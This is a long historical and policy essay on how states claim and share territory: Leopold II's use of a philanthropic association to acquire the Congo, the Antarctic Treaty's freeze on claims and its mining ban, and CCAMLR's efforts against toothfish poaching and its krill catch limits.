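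African rulers usually understood the treaties they signed as pacts of friendship or protection from attack. The Tukulor and Mandinka empires in West Africa made treaties with France, and the Tukulor helped it fight other societies. France attacked both empires within a few years and had conquered them by 1898. The Mandinka ruler Samori slowed the French by destroying crops and land in their path, which also ruined the farming his own people depended on. In German East Africa, the colonial government forced people to grow cotton for export, which set off the armed Maji Maji revolt in 1905.

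Some Africans limited the damage. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent. Elsewhere, rulers bargained over how far their lands extended, and Paine and colleagues found that older political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly shaped 66 of the 107 colonial borders. Peoples without a central state had less protection, because no single treaty covered them and rival powers could each claim a part. The border between Ghana and Togo divides the Ewe, who later asked for reunification but did not get it. Most African countries kept the colonial borders at independence, so bargains between European governments still determine which peoples share a state.

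## Leopold II's International African Association as cover for appropriation

The largest share of the Congo basin went to a society that called itself international and philanthropic but was controlled by King Leopold II of Belgium. He wanted a colony and his government did not, so he could not annex land in Belgium's name. Instead he set up several organisations with similar names, persuaded the powers to recognise one of them as a government, and made himself its king.

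### From a conference to a colony

In September 1876 Leopold invited explorers, scientists and representatives of interested countries to a geographical conference in Brussels. They founded the International African Association, which was to build scientific stations in central Africa and help suppress the slave trade. It looked like a shared enterprise, with national committees in most European countries and the United States, and an international committee that the delegates elected Leopold to head. But the international committee met only once more, in June 1877, and some national committees worked for their own governments. Brazza, whose treaties won land for France, was nominally an agent of the French committee.

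Stanley returned in 1877 from a journey down the Congo and told newspaper readers that the river would become the great trade route of the region. Leopold hired him and in 1878 formed the Committee for Studies of the Upper Congo with money from bankers and merchants. Its declared purpose was to find out whether ships could use the river and whether trade would pay. Stanley also had orders to obtain concessions from local rulers. *Commerce, race, and diplomacy* (Wiley, 1989) reports that after Stanley sailed in 1879, Leopold secretly dissolved the committee and became the sole director of Stanley's work.

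The king now acted through the International Association of the Congo, which historians date to either 1879 or 1882. Stanley at first sought exclusive trading rights for it. When France ratified Brazza's treaty in November 1882, trading rights no longer seemed enough to keep a rival state out, and Leopold began to claim sovereignty as well.

The historian Pierre-Luc Plasman notes in *Le Gouvernement bicéphale de l'état indépendant du Congo et le red rubber* that confusion between the African and Congo associations helped hide a personal interest behind a common cause. Even governments confused the two. A Belgian foreign minister's report of March 1885, in the Chambre des Représentants' *Déclarations du 23 février 1885*, credits the African Association with the treaties and the Congo Association with American recognition.

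Leopold's lobbyist in Washington, the businessman and former diplomat Henry Sanford, encouraged the same confusion. He courted politicians who wanted Black Americans to emigrate to Africa and others who wanted markets for American exports. The Daily Telegraph (Napier)'s *Opening of the United States Congress* reported that the president's annual message of December 1883 proposed joint action with other powers to secure free trade in the Congo valley. On 22 April 1884 the United States became the first country to recognise the Congo Association's flag as that of a friendly government, in return for a promise of free trade. According to Swanepoel (2025), in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884*, Leopold never meant to keep the promise, because his agents were signing treaties with chiefs to give the association a monopoly.

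Two days later the Earl of Fife asked the House of Lords what this organisation was. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, he described a body that had 13 steamers and flew its own flag "over half a continent". The foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied that the king promoted it "not as a Sovereign, but as an individual", on philanthropic grounds, though not entirely without commercial aims. Leopold's cabinet secretary then assured Granville that the association would never become a commercial undertaking. Hansard also records that on 5 May a minister confirmed in the Commons that the association's treaties shut out all other traders.

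Germany recognised the association in November 1884 and Britain in December, and the other powers at Berlin had followed by the end of the conference. In April 1885 the Belgian parliament allowed Leopold to head a second state, in a union that it called "exclusively personal". That summer he proclaimed the Congo Free State, with himself as absolute monarch. Governments that had thought they were recognising a charity now had diplomatic relations with him. In his letter informing the American president, which the US State Department published, he began by recalling that the United States had recognised the association's flag.

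### Why the powers accepted it

Each of the main powers feared a rival's control of the Congo more than it wanted the river for itself. Britain worried about French tariffs, so in February 1884 it agreed to recognise Portugal's old claim to the river's mouth in return for low duties. France and Germany rejected the deal, British merchants opposed it, and it was never ratified. A neutral zone open to everyone's trade was an acceptable second choice for all the main powers.

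Suppose three powers each value their own colony at 10, a neutral zone at 6 and a rival's colony at 1. If each is equally likely to win a contest for the territory, the contest is worth 4 to each on average, before subtracting the resources spent on it. All three therefore prefer the neutral zone. If they suspect fraud, and a false neutral zone is worth 1, like a rival's colony, they should still accept the offer as long as the chance that it is genuine exceeds 60 per cent.

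Leopold then made refusal much less attractive. On 23 April 1884 he gave France the right of first refusal if the association ever had to sell its territory, and France agreed to respect its possessions. The French expected him to run out of money soon. The British, Germans and Portuguese did too, so they now had to support him to keep France out. In the example, Britain's alternative to the neutral zone falls from a contest worth 4 to a French colony worth 1, so Britain should back Leopold even if there is only a small chance that he is honest.

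British officials had serious doubts about Leopold. In July 1884 Sir Thomas Lister of the Foreign Office wrote that the association "cheats the natives out of their lands and sovereign rights" to sell them to the highest bidder. The government considered sending Bismarck its evidence but dropped the idea when it heard he was planning a conference. Bismarck wanted the association recognised, and Britain needed his goodwill on other matters. The British ambassador in Berlin also expected a scramble for territory soon after the conference, and warned that the lack of a British treaty by then would badly hurt the association. Granville thought the association's government probably existed only on paper. A colleague proposed calling the association an "inchoate state", a provisional status much like the inchoate title that Huber later allowed to discoverers.

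Shortly before the conference closed, Granville learned that the association's agents had flogged runaway Hausa workers, who were British subjects from the Gold Coast. One man died after 600 lashes. In April Granville let Leopold recruit replacements in Sierra Leone. Britain had good evidence about the association and chose to recognise it anyway, because the association would probably harm Africans, whereas a French colony would harm British merchants. This makes it hard to argue that the powers were simply deceived.

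### Land and rubber

The Free State was short of money from the start. The Berlin Act barred import duties, a common source of colonial revenue. Leopold spent tens of millions of francs of his own and could not borrow as much as he needed. In 1890 the powers let him charge import duties, but the deficit kept growing.

Leopold turned to the land, using a decree of July 1885 that had declared "vacant" land state property. Officials came to treat almost everything outside villages and planted fields as vacant, including forests where people hunted and gathered. This repeated the logic of terra nullius inside a state's borders. From 1890, according to an article on CongoForum, further decrees reserved one zone of the ivory trade for private companies and a much larger one for the king. Albert Thys, an associate of Leopold with companies in the Congo, attacked the policy and broke with him. Foreign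 merchants were still free to trade, but in most of the country the state owned whatever they might have wanted to buy. Leopold could claim that this respected free trade only through what the article calls sophistry.

By 1892 the main demand was for wild rubber. Few people would willingly do the hard work of collecting it, so officials demanded it as a labour tax and had soldiers enforce it by taking hostages, burning villages and killing people who refused. For a time officials received a share of the profits. Plasman shows that in 1891 the secretary of state, Edmond van Eetvelde, thought one district commissioner was too keen on levies and might alienate the population, but a year later he advised the king to press the same man for rubber.

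The state also gave police powers to companies that held rubber concessions. In theory, a village that did not deliver its quota was in rebellion, and the company could send armed men. Émile Lemery, who ran one of these firms, admitted to friends that its rubber stank of blood. The rubber districts covered only about a quarter of the country, and not all of them suffered at once. Leopold eventually handled about 100 million francs and spent much of it on buildings and public works in Belgium.

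### How many people died

Nobody knows how many Congolese died as a result. The best-known figure is 10 million victims between 1880 and 1919, which Sanderson (2022) traces to the American writer Adam Hochschild. Any such figure depends on the size of the initial population, and the early estimates of that are very weak. Kivilu (1974) points out that Stanley simply extrapolated his figure of 27 million from 806,300 people. Sanderson found that demographers writing about the Congo between 1885 and 1955 were very pessimistic about its population but had no reliable data to support this.

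Later work suggests a population of 10 to 15 million in 1885 and about 10 million in 1930, a fall of at most 5 million. This fall is not a death toll either, because it includes births that never happened and leaves out deaths that new births made up for. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the decline mainly to infertility caused by disease. This makes 10 million killings implausible, but it does not clear the regime, which may have helped disease spread by moving soldiers and porters. The evidence for mass violence in the rubber districts does not depend on any of these totals.

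### The reform campaign and annexation

Leopold had justified his state as a humanitarian project, so his critics could judge it by that standard. The African American writer George Washington Williams denounced its treatment of Africans in the early 1890s, with little effect. Foreign governments reacted much more strongly in 1895, when an officer of the Free State hanged an Irish trader, Charles Stokes, after an irregular trial. British and German newspapers then took up the abuse of Africans as well.

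The king responded with a commission to protect the native population, which Plasman (2015) describes as powerless and almost an empty shell. Other measures, including inspections and the appointment of professional magistrates, had more substance. Plasman credits Leopold with using his full influence between 1899 and 1901 to stop the companies' atrocities. But soon afterwards Leopold was dismissing all criticism as English jealousy.

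The British journalist Edmund Morel led a new campaign through the Congo Reform Association, and in 1904 Britain published a damning report by its consul Roger Casement. Leopold had to send a commission of inquiry, which confirmed Casement's main findings in 1905. The Belgian parliament began the process of annexing the Congo in 1906, and Belgium took it over on 15 November 1908.

### How to tell a trustee from a cover

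An international trustee is supposed to hold a territory for the benefit of others. Its stated aims are poor evidence that it does, because Leopold's associations also stated admirable aims. It is more useful to ask who controls the trustee and who gains from it, including who owns its profits.

| Question | Genuine trusteeship | Leopold's Congo Association |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Several parties, none of them dominant | Leopold |
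| Who audits it? | People it cannot dismiss | Nobody independent |
| Who owns the residual profit? | The intended beneficiaries, under a fixed rule | Leopold |
| Who can dissolve it? | Its members, acting together | Leopold |
| Do those affected have a voice? | They can vote, or complain to an independent court | No |

One bad answer is weak evidence that an organization is a cover for appropriation. A charity with one donor may let that donor choose its directors, and well-meaning governments may give the inhabitants no vote, which is unjust but not a disguise. The worst combination is one person appointing the leaders and keeping the profit, because that person has the means and the motive to exploit the territory. By contrast, member states elect the council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which controls mining on the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

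Much of the evidence about Leopold was available in 1884. The agreement with France was especially revealing, because a trustee that holds land for everyone should not promise one country the first chance to buy it. But a government that had applied the test to the African Association of 1876 would have found national committees and an elected chairman, and might have been satisfied. Governments need to apply the test to whichever body holds the treaties and the money, and repeat it whenever that body changes.

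### Whether enforcement was the real problem

Leopold's deception arguably mattered less than the powers' failure to enforce his promises. The king's lawyer, Sam Wiener, wrote in 1901 that the Free State was an absolute monarchy limited only by its commitments under the Berlin Act. Those commitments banned trade monopolies and required the protection of Africans, so a court or commission able to enforce them might have stopped the rubber regime. The state had broadly kept to the Act until about 1892, when its deficit pushed it towards forced labour. Openly owning a colony did not prevent similar abuses. France never pretended that its own Congo colony was international, yet from 1899 it granted much of the territory to companies that also forced people to collect rubber.

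These are good reasons to doubt that a more honest claimant would have treated the Congolese well. But enforcement was missing partly because the cover had worked. Article 8 of the Berlin Act assigned an international commission to supervise the trade rules, but only where no power exercised sovereignty or a protectorate. The powers removed Leopold's territory from that supervision when they recognised his state, and they never set up the commission anyway. Each could then complain about the Free State, but none had the right to inspect its accounts or replace its ruler. The monopoly treaties also predate the deficit, so lack of money cannot explain all the bad faith.

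Fife had suggested in April 1884 that Britain should secure a share in the association's management, and he mentioned proposals for joint control by the European powers. Leopold still needed recognition then, so governments could have demanded seats on a governing board and access to the accounts in return. By the time Casement reported, they had granted recognition and lost that leverage. Annexation made the Congo's rulers answerable to a parliament in Brussels, where the Congolese had no vote.

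## The Antarctic Treaty: freezing claims instead of settling them

The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 could not agree on whether any existing claim was valid, and they have never settled who owns the continent, but they agreed to make no new claims. The powers in Berlin, by contrast, had agreed on how to claim African land and went on claiming it.

### Three governments on one peninsula

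By the 1950s Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Norway, France, Argentina and Chile had claimed parts of Antarctica, mostly as wedges that met at the South Pole. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and made none, though both reserved their rights. A draft American policy circulated in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957) identified two large unclaimed areas, one between 90 and 150 degrees west and the other inland of the Norwegian claim.

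The worst dispute was over the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America. Britain's sector covered all of Argentina's and all but the westernmost ten degrees of Chile's (Hayton, 1960, *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*). Howkins (2008), in *Frozen Empires*, notes that Britain first claimed the region in 1908 with a decree that accidentally included part of Patagonia and was not corrected until 1917. Argentina and Chile made their claims during the Second World War, and all three countries then built bases and sent each other protests. In February 1948 the Chilean president became the first head of state to visit Antarctica, where he praised six men who had spent the winter at a base to demonstrate Chilean sovereignty. As in Greenland, each claimant had a reason to do more than its rivals.

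From 1949 the three governments exchanged statements that they saw no need for naval visits beyond routine ones. These statements did not prevent a confrontation on land at Hope Bay, where a British ship put a civilian party ashore on 1 February 1952 to reopen a base and Argentines already there forced the party back on board. The Falkland Islands government reported that the Argentines had fired shots over the landing party, according to the title of a document held by the University of Tasmania. The islands' governor telegraphed London that "this presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. Argentina said its commander had acted in error. The governor then visited Hope Bay in a frigate and, according to Hansard, the British reopened the base without further trouble.

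Britain next went to court, applying to the International Court of Justice in May 1955 against both Argentina and Chile. Both refused to accept the court's jurisdiction, and the judges removed the cases from their list in March 1956, according to the International Court of Justice's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Argentina)*. The Palmas and Clipperton disputes had ended in awards only because both sides agreed to arbitration. Britain's applications show that Dobransky (2014) is too sweeping in writing, in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, that no claimant would risk going to court. Dobransky adds that some thought even a willingness to go would look like weakness.

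Plans for joint rule also failed. In 1948 the United States proposed a United Nations trusteeship over Antarctica, and then a condominium, in which it and the seven claimants would merge their claims and govern together. Chile would discuss the subject only with Argentina, according to press reports in Papers Past's *Rival Claims in Antarctic*. Chile's counter-proposal, the Escudero Plan, was to shelve the territorial question and cooperate in the meantime. Washington did not endorse it for years. Julio Escudero was one of the three men who signed the treaty for Chile in 1959.

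The International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958, changed the situation. Twelve countries worked in Antarctica under a gentleman's agreement that nobody would gain politically from it. The Soviet Union built stations on land that Australia claimed and showed signs of staying. The American draft policy of 1957 set 1 January 1959, just after the programme ended, as a tentative date for announcing a claim. Its drafters recognised that an American claim might provoke a Soviet one, so a new race was a real possibility.

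### The talks of 1958–59

In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries in the programme to a conference. Preparatory talks lasted until October 1959 (Beck, 1985, *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*). An archive list at Stellenbosch University shows eleven meetings in July and August 1958. The group agreed at its 46th meeting to hold the conference in October.

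Two days before that meeting, the Soviet ambassador invited the American negotiator, Paul Daniels, to lunch. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) shows that they went through the draft point by point. Both thought their disagreement over the article on claims might be a misunderstanding. After two more conversations that week, Daniels concluded that the two governments still disagreed only about which other countries could join and how to settle disputes.

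The Soviet ambassador wanted membership open to other countries with an interest in Antarctica. The United States did not want to admit communist governments that it did not recognise, or countries with what the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* called "a merely political interest". They agreed that any member of the United Nations could join, and that other countries could join by unanimous invitation. Britain and the United States also wanted a court to have compulsory jurisdiction over disputes, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused. A dispute therefore goes to the International Court only if every party consents, a rule that would not have helped Britain in 1955.

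Delegations at the conference disagreed over nuclear explosions. Australia and Argentina jointly proposed to allow non-military explosions after notice and consultation, but Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* shows that Argentina, Chile, New Zealand and the Soviet Union all preferred a complete ban. The United States gave way, which *Cold Calculations*, a history of the episode, attributes partly to American doubts about the usefulness of such explosions and partly to the propaganda and strategic value of a finished treaty.

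The treaty could not take effect until all twelve signatories had ratified it. In the two-state game, a state that holds back alone gets nothing, and this rule removed that danger among the signatories. The United States had insisted in its position paper that the treaty not take effect without the Soviet Union and all seven claimants. Argentina, Australia and Chile were the last to ratify, all on 23 June 1961.

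### What Article IV does

The central bargain is in Article IV, which the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) prints in full. Its first paragraph protects the positions that governments already held, in three clauses:

- A state that had claimed territory does not renounce its claim by signing.
- A state that had made no claim, but had grounds for one, does not lose or weaken those grounds. The United States, for example, could point to its explorers' discoveries.
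- Signing does not affect whether a state recognises anyone else's claim, or anyone else's grounds for one.

Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim". A Soviet station on land claimed by Australia therefore does not support a Soviet claim or weaken Australia's, and an Australian station next to it would not strengthen Australia's either. The paragraph also bans new claims and the enlargement of existing ones during that time.

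| Position in 1959 | Example | What it kept | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Australia | Its claim, as strong as before | Strengthening or enlarging the claim |
| Potential claimant | United States | Its grounds for a claim | Making the claim while the treaty lasts |
| No claim, recognises none | Japan | Freedom to reject every claim | Very little, as it had renounced any Antarctic claim in its 1951 peace treaty |

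Each government could report at home that it had conceded nothing about ownership. None has had to change its position since. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) still lists the United States and Russia as maintaining a "basis of claim".

The freeze also saves money. Suppose two rivals each keep a station, at a cost of 5 a year, only to stop the other from gaining an advantage in a future lawsuit. In 30 years they spend 300 between them, and neither claim gains on the other. Under Article IV, they can close both stations without changing their legal positions. This is the least wasteful rule from the island example, under which no act gives title. Governments adopted it for Antarctica by contract, without deciding who the owner was.

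Article IV works like a "critical date" in a lawsuit and created the same incentive to act just before it. Hayton pointed out that the gentleman's agreement lapsed at the end of 1958, so anything a government did between then and the treaty's entry into force earned "full credit" towards a claim. In February 1960, two American icebreakers pushed through nearly a thousand miles of ice to the last unseen coast of the unclaimed sector, which the Soviet Union had planned to reach first. A desire for prestige could explain the voyage as well as a desire for title, and neither country made a claim.

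Freezing territorial claims leaves jurisdiction over people in Antarctica partly unsettled. Inspectors and exchange scientists answer only to their own country's courts. For everyone else, the signatories agreed only to consult if they disagree about jurisdiction. If one tourist attacked another on the Antarctic Peninsula, Britain, Argentina and Chile could each claim that the crime happened on its territory.

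The treaty has no end date, although Howkins describes it as having an initial term of thirty years. Its text only allows any voting member to call a review conference after that time. If the conference approved an amendment that did not take effect within two years, any party could leave by giving two years' notice. No government asked for a conference when the thirty years ended in 1991.

### Soldiers, inspectors and votes

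Freezing claims would not by itself have stopped a government from fortifying part of Antarctica and holding it by force. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support research and other peaceful work. Countries with a vote can check compliance by sending observers to any station at any time and by flying over any area. All members must also announce their expeditions and stations in advance.

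These inspection rights are stronger than the visiting rights on the Moon, where a state could keep visitors away by installing a delicate telescope that they might disturb. No outside power had such rights in Leopold's Congo. A country in Antarctica can still take the best site for its station, but it cannot legally shut inspectors out. The Soviet Union accepted these terms without much enthusiasm. At the second meeting under the treaty, its delegates were friendly but had so far avoided mentioning inspection, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report on the Second Consultative Meeting Under the Antarctic Treaty*.

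New rules need the approval of every country with a vote. The twelve original signatories have permanent votes. A country that joins later has one only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity", for example by running a station or sending an expedition. Governments therefore still have a political reason to be present in Antarctica, though they now gain a vote by it rather than land. The veto protects the bargain in Article IV because claimants can block any rule that treats their sectors as common property, and other voting countries can block any rule that treats them as owned. It also lets one government block a conservation measure that all the others want.

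### Minerals as a second test

Mining threatened to force governments to settle who owned the land, a question Article IV had put off. Scientists can share Antarctica without knowing who owns it, but a mining company needs an authority to grant it an exclusive site and collect the royalties. On the peninsula, three governments could each demand that role.

The voting members decided in 1981 to negotiate rules before anyone found a deposit worth mining, and they adopted a minerals convention in 1988. As Rabitz describes it, the convention set out how to authorise and inspect mines, protect the environment and hold operators liable for damage. Nineteen states signed it, but Australia and France then turned against it because of the harm they expected mining to do. Other signatories followed, and the convention never gained enough ratifications to take effect. The members quickly negotiated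 a replacement, the Madrid Protocol of 1991, which has been in force since 1998 and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

Rabitz takes the convention's collapse as a warning that a sudden change of mind in a few capitals can undo years of negotiation. That is fair, but the collapse did not start a race. While the members argued about mining, Article IV still prevented anyone from gaining land by starting to mine, and the members eventually agreed on a ban, which was stricter than the convention they had abandoned. The ban was easier to agree on in one respect, because nobody had to decide who would be paid, and it helped that nobody knew whether there was anything to mine.

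The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say that it expires in 2048. Until January of that year, members can change the Protocol only if all voting members agree. After that, Article 25 lets any voting member call a review conference, which could approve an amendment by a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991. To take effect, the amendment would then need ratification by three-quarters of the current voting members, including all 26. Any of the 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by refusing to ratify. The ban would also continue until there were binding rules on mining in force that safeguarded the positions Article IV protects.

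A determined state could still leave the Protocol, but not before 2053. If a conference adopted an amendment that had not taken effect within three years, any party could give notice and leave two years later. The state would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty, including the freeze on claims, which the 2048 date does not affect. Its mining company would have no title that other governments had to respect. Investors might accept that for a very rich deposit, but probably not for an ordinary one.

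### Whether there was anything worth taking

Sceptics can argue that the treaty has lasted only because Antarctica is worth so little, and that governments therefore gave up very little in 1959. According to Dobransky, American officials wrote in 1954 that the continent had "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance". Howkins argues that research during the Geophysical Year helped convince Britain that the peninsula was not worth the cost of defending an exclusive claim.

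Low value had not stopped states from racing for Antarctica before then, however. Argentina and Britain came close to fighting over Hope Bay, and the officials who called Antarctica worthless in 1954 added that its importance "could conceivably increase greatly" with new technology. Much of Africa had also looked unpromising to the governments that rushed to claim it. The treaty deserves credit for stopping some states that were able to make claims in Antarctica and had seriously considered it.

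The objection is stronger against the mining ban. Nobody has yet proved that Antarctica holds large mineral deposits, let alone that a company could mine them at a profit through ice and in winter darkness. A government loses almost nothing by giving up a mine that may not exist, and no rich find has yet tested the ban. Fish and krill are a better test, because companies can already sell them.

### A club for countries with stations

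The twelve founders were the countries that had done research in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year. India tried in 1956 and 1958 to have the United Nations discuss the continent. Poland, with Soviet support, asked to attend the 1959 conference but was not admitted. Howkins calls the result an "exclusive club" and even a "frozen empire", in which Britain exchanged formal claims for informal influence. Members have also opposed treating Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, a principle that would give every country a share in its benefits.

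Argentina and Chile were founders, so the treaty was not simply a club of rich states, but a country must still pay for research to get a vote. One that cannot afford a station or a serious expedition may join and attend meetings, but it cannot block decisions. Arvanitidis and Almyriotou (2021), in *The commons institution of Antarctica*, judge the system to be functional, credible and successful. However, they measure credibility by how its committed members see it, so their verdict does not address the complaint of the countries outside.

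Those countries have lost far less than Africans did, and the members have not enriched themselves with Antarctica's minerals. Outsiders did lack a say in the rules, but many later gained one. Poland gained a vote in 1977 and India in 1983. Malaysia, which began a campaign against the system at the United Nations in 1983, joined the treaty in 2011. Fifty-eight states are now members, and about half can vote.

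## Toothfish and krill: Antarctic rules when the resource is valuable

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing for toothfish, krill and other species in the Southern Ocean, under a convention with the same initials. The Antarctic Treaty's members negotiated the convention, which took effect in 1982 and leaves the treaty's freeze on territorial claims in place. Twenty-six countries and the European Union now belong to the commission, which meets every October in Hobart, Australia. The waters it regulates extend farther north than the treaty area, to islands governed as national territory, such as Kerguelen (France) and Heard (Australia).

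### How the commission regulates fishing

CCAMLR's convention sets a stricter standard than many fishing bodies do, which consider only how much of a species boats can take each year without exhausting it. Under the convention, fishing must also leave enough for the animals that eat the species, and must not risk ecosystem changes that would take more than two or three decades to reverse. But the convention defines conservation to include "rational use", and members disagree about how much fishing that allows.

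The commission sets a yearly catch limit for each fishery without dividing it among countries. Licensed boats fish until the reported total reaches the limit, and then the fishery closes. Each crew therefore has a reason to fish quickly, much as Haddock's farmers had a reason to settle early. Late reports can push the catch over the limit. *Patagonian Toothfish*, Lack and Sant's 2001 study for the wildlife-trade monitoring network TRAFFIC, describes a season near South Georgia when boats exceeded the 4,036-tonne limit by 74 tonnes because Chile sent in its figures late.

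New rules need consensus, so a single member can block one. Enforcement depends mainly on the country whose flag a boat flies. In the 1990s some countries, including Belize and Panama, registered foreign boats for a fee and did little to make them obey international rules.

### Poaching in the 1990s

Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, live in deep water and can reach more than 50 years of age. Large-scale fishing for them began in the early 1990s, after other stocks collapsed, and soon spread to remote islands with few patrols. Fishery managers group illegal catches with unreported and unregulated ones, partly because a boat from a non-member country may not be breaking any law that binds it. "Illegal" is shorthand here for all three. Lack and Sant collected CCAMLR's estimates for its own waters, in tonnes:

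| Season | Reported legal catch | Illegal catch, members' boats | Illegal catch, other boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996/97 | 10,371 | 37,270 | 14,730 |
| 1997/98 | 11,170 | 13,400 | 9,015 |
| 1998/99 | 17,278 | 4,080 | 2,333 |
| 1999/2000 | 13,689 | 0 | 6,546 |

In the first of these seasons, the illegal catch was five times the legal one, and boats flying members' flags took more than 70 per cent of the illegal catch. Non-members' boats became the main problem only later. Catches around South Africa's Prince Edward Islands quickly fell to about a tenth of their initial level. A New Zealand government statement, in Scoop's *New Controls Against Illegal Fishing*, estimated that the poachers had also killed between 175,000 and 250,000 seabirds.

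### How members fought it

Members first policed their own boats and waters. Chile raised its fines and closed its ports to boats without satellite tracking. France and Australia arrested 18 vessels around their islands between 1997 and 1999, according to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*. A government can arrest a foreign boat in those waters without the flag state's consent.

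In 1999 members agreed on a catch documentation scheme, which bound them from May 2000. Officials certify where a boat caught its toothfish, and members refuse imports without the papers. This resembles the refusal of recognition in the two-state game, because a poacher can still take the fish but has trouble selling them at full price. The scheme depended on officials certifying catches honestly, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean* accused Uruguay and Russia, both members, of validating documents for illegal catches.

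Port controls made poached toothfish harder to land. Port Louis in Mauritius and Walvis Bay in Namibia, once the main harbours for it, eventually stopped accepting known illegal landings. By 2005 CCAMLR required its members to inspect every fishing vessel that entered their ports with toothfish on board. It also lists offending vessels, which members must not license or help to transfer fish at sea. CCAMLR dates the listing procedure to 1997, although Lack and Sant describe a non-binding resolution on blacklisting in 2000 as a breakthrough.

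The poachers adapted. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) traced 72 suspect vessels from 1995 to 2009 and found that they had moved from members' flags to those of weakly governed countries. In the last five years of that period, Togo and Equatorial Guinea accounted for 61 per cent of the records that named a flag. Governments extended their patrols in response, and in 2003 several jointly chased the *Viarsa 1* for 7,200 kilometres from Heard Island before arresting it in the South Atlantic. The captain of a boat caught a year earlier suggested that its fleet had sacrificed its two oldest vessels to save the more valuable ones.

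Sea Shepherd, a private activist group with no power of arrest, carried out the best-known pursuit. Its target, the fishing ship *Thunder*, had been on blacklists for years, and Interpol had issued a notice about it in 2013. Malaysia stopped the ship in 2014 but released it after a $90,000 fine. That December, Sea Shepherd found it setting illegal nets in the Southern Ocean and followed it for 110 days, until it sank in April 2015 off São Tomé and Príncipe, a small country outside CCAMLR. A court there sentenced the captain and two engineers to about three years in prison each and fined them $17 million in total, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *International Cooperation Leads to Illegal Fishing Conviction of Captain, Crew* (2015).

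### Whether poaching really fell

TRAFFIC reports that CCAMLR's estimate of the illegal catch had fallen to 3,615 tonnes in 2006/07, or 11 per cent of all landings. COLTO, an association of licensed toothfish companies, estimates that the illegal catch averaged less than 250 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2020.

These figures are uncertain. Estimates of the peak range from about 35,000 tonnes, in *Global Cooperation among Diverse Organizations to Reduce Illegal Fishing* (Österblom and Bodin 2012), to the 52,000 in the table. Lack and Sant also used trade records to estimate that the worldwide illegal catch in 1999/2000 was between 21,500 and 33,800 tonnes, when CCAMLR's figure was about 8,500. Some of the early decline therefore probably occurred because illegal fishers got better at hiding their catch. CCAMLR has published no estimates for one part of the ocean since 2011 because of problems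 with the method.

Counts of boats are better evidence because they do not depend on guesses about each boat's catch. COLTO counts more than 55 illegal vessels in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Australian government estimated 20 to 30 in about 2003, and Sea Shepherd's *Massive victory in the fight illegal fishing* reports six known vessels at the time of the *Thunder* chase. None of these sources is neutral, but they agree that the number fell.

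CCAMLR's estimate of poaching fell by 88 per cent before the documentation scheme took effect, so the scheme cannot explain the first drop. Arrests and pressure on members' own fleets are more likely causes. Members got poaching under control while the price of toothfish rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to around $30 in CCAMLR's more recent account, so falling demand is an unlikely cause.

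### A krill limit that boats can now reach

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals eat, and that companies turn into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. Nearly all the argument is about the south-west Atlantic sector, which includes the Antarctic Peninsula. CCAMLR's overall limit there is 5.61 million tonnes a year, but members agreed to catch no more than 620,000 tonnes, the "trigger level", until they had divided the overall limit among smaller areas. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) explains that the trigger level is the sum of the largest catches that boats had reported in each part of the sector when members set it, and is not based on a survey of krill.

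A separate, temporary measure spread the 620,000 tonnes over four subareas and allowed at most 155,000 in the one around the peninsula. It expired in late 2024 because members could not agree to renew it. Mongabay's *More krill fishing and no new protected areas for Antarctic seas* (2024) reported that China and Russia had blocked the renewal. Australia and the United States later blamed one member without naming it. China replied that nobody had asked for the measure to expire and that the expiry was written into the measure itself.

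In the next season boats reached the trigger level for the first time and exceeded it by 4,917 tonnes. They took about 58 per cent of the catch, some 360,000 tonnes, around the peninsula, more than twice what the lapsed measure would have allowed. Chile's boats left voluntarily when they reached the old limit for the subarea. An industry association had also promised to keep to the old distribution, but some governments complained that it had not. The season ended early in August 2025. In 2026 the fishery closed on 12 August, more than three months ahead of schedule. Walters (2026) observed in *The krill crisis* that the fleet now seemed able to take its full allowance much faster than before.

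The trigger level stopped the fishing, with an overshoot of less than 1 per cent in the first year, but it could not control where the boats went.

### A small share of the krill, or too much in one place

States that want a larger catch point out that 620,000 tonnes is only 11 per cent of the overall limit. That limit is meant to be a cautious fraction of the stock, so boats take an even smaller share of all the krill. CCAMLR's scientists once supported a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the peninsula subarea alone, more than boats may now take in the whole sector. China argues that boats naturally gather where krill do, and that this caused no ecological harm in 2024/25.

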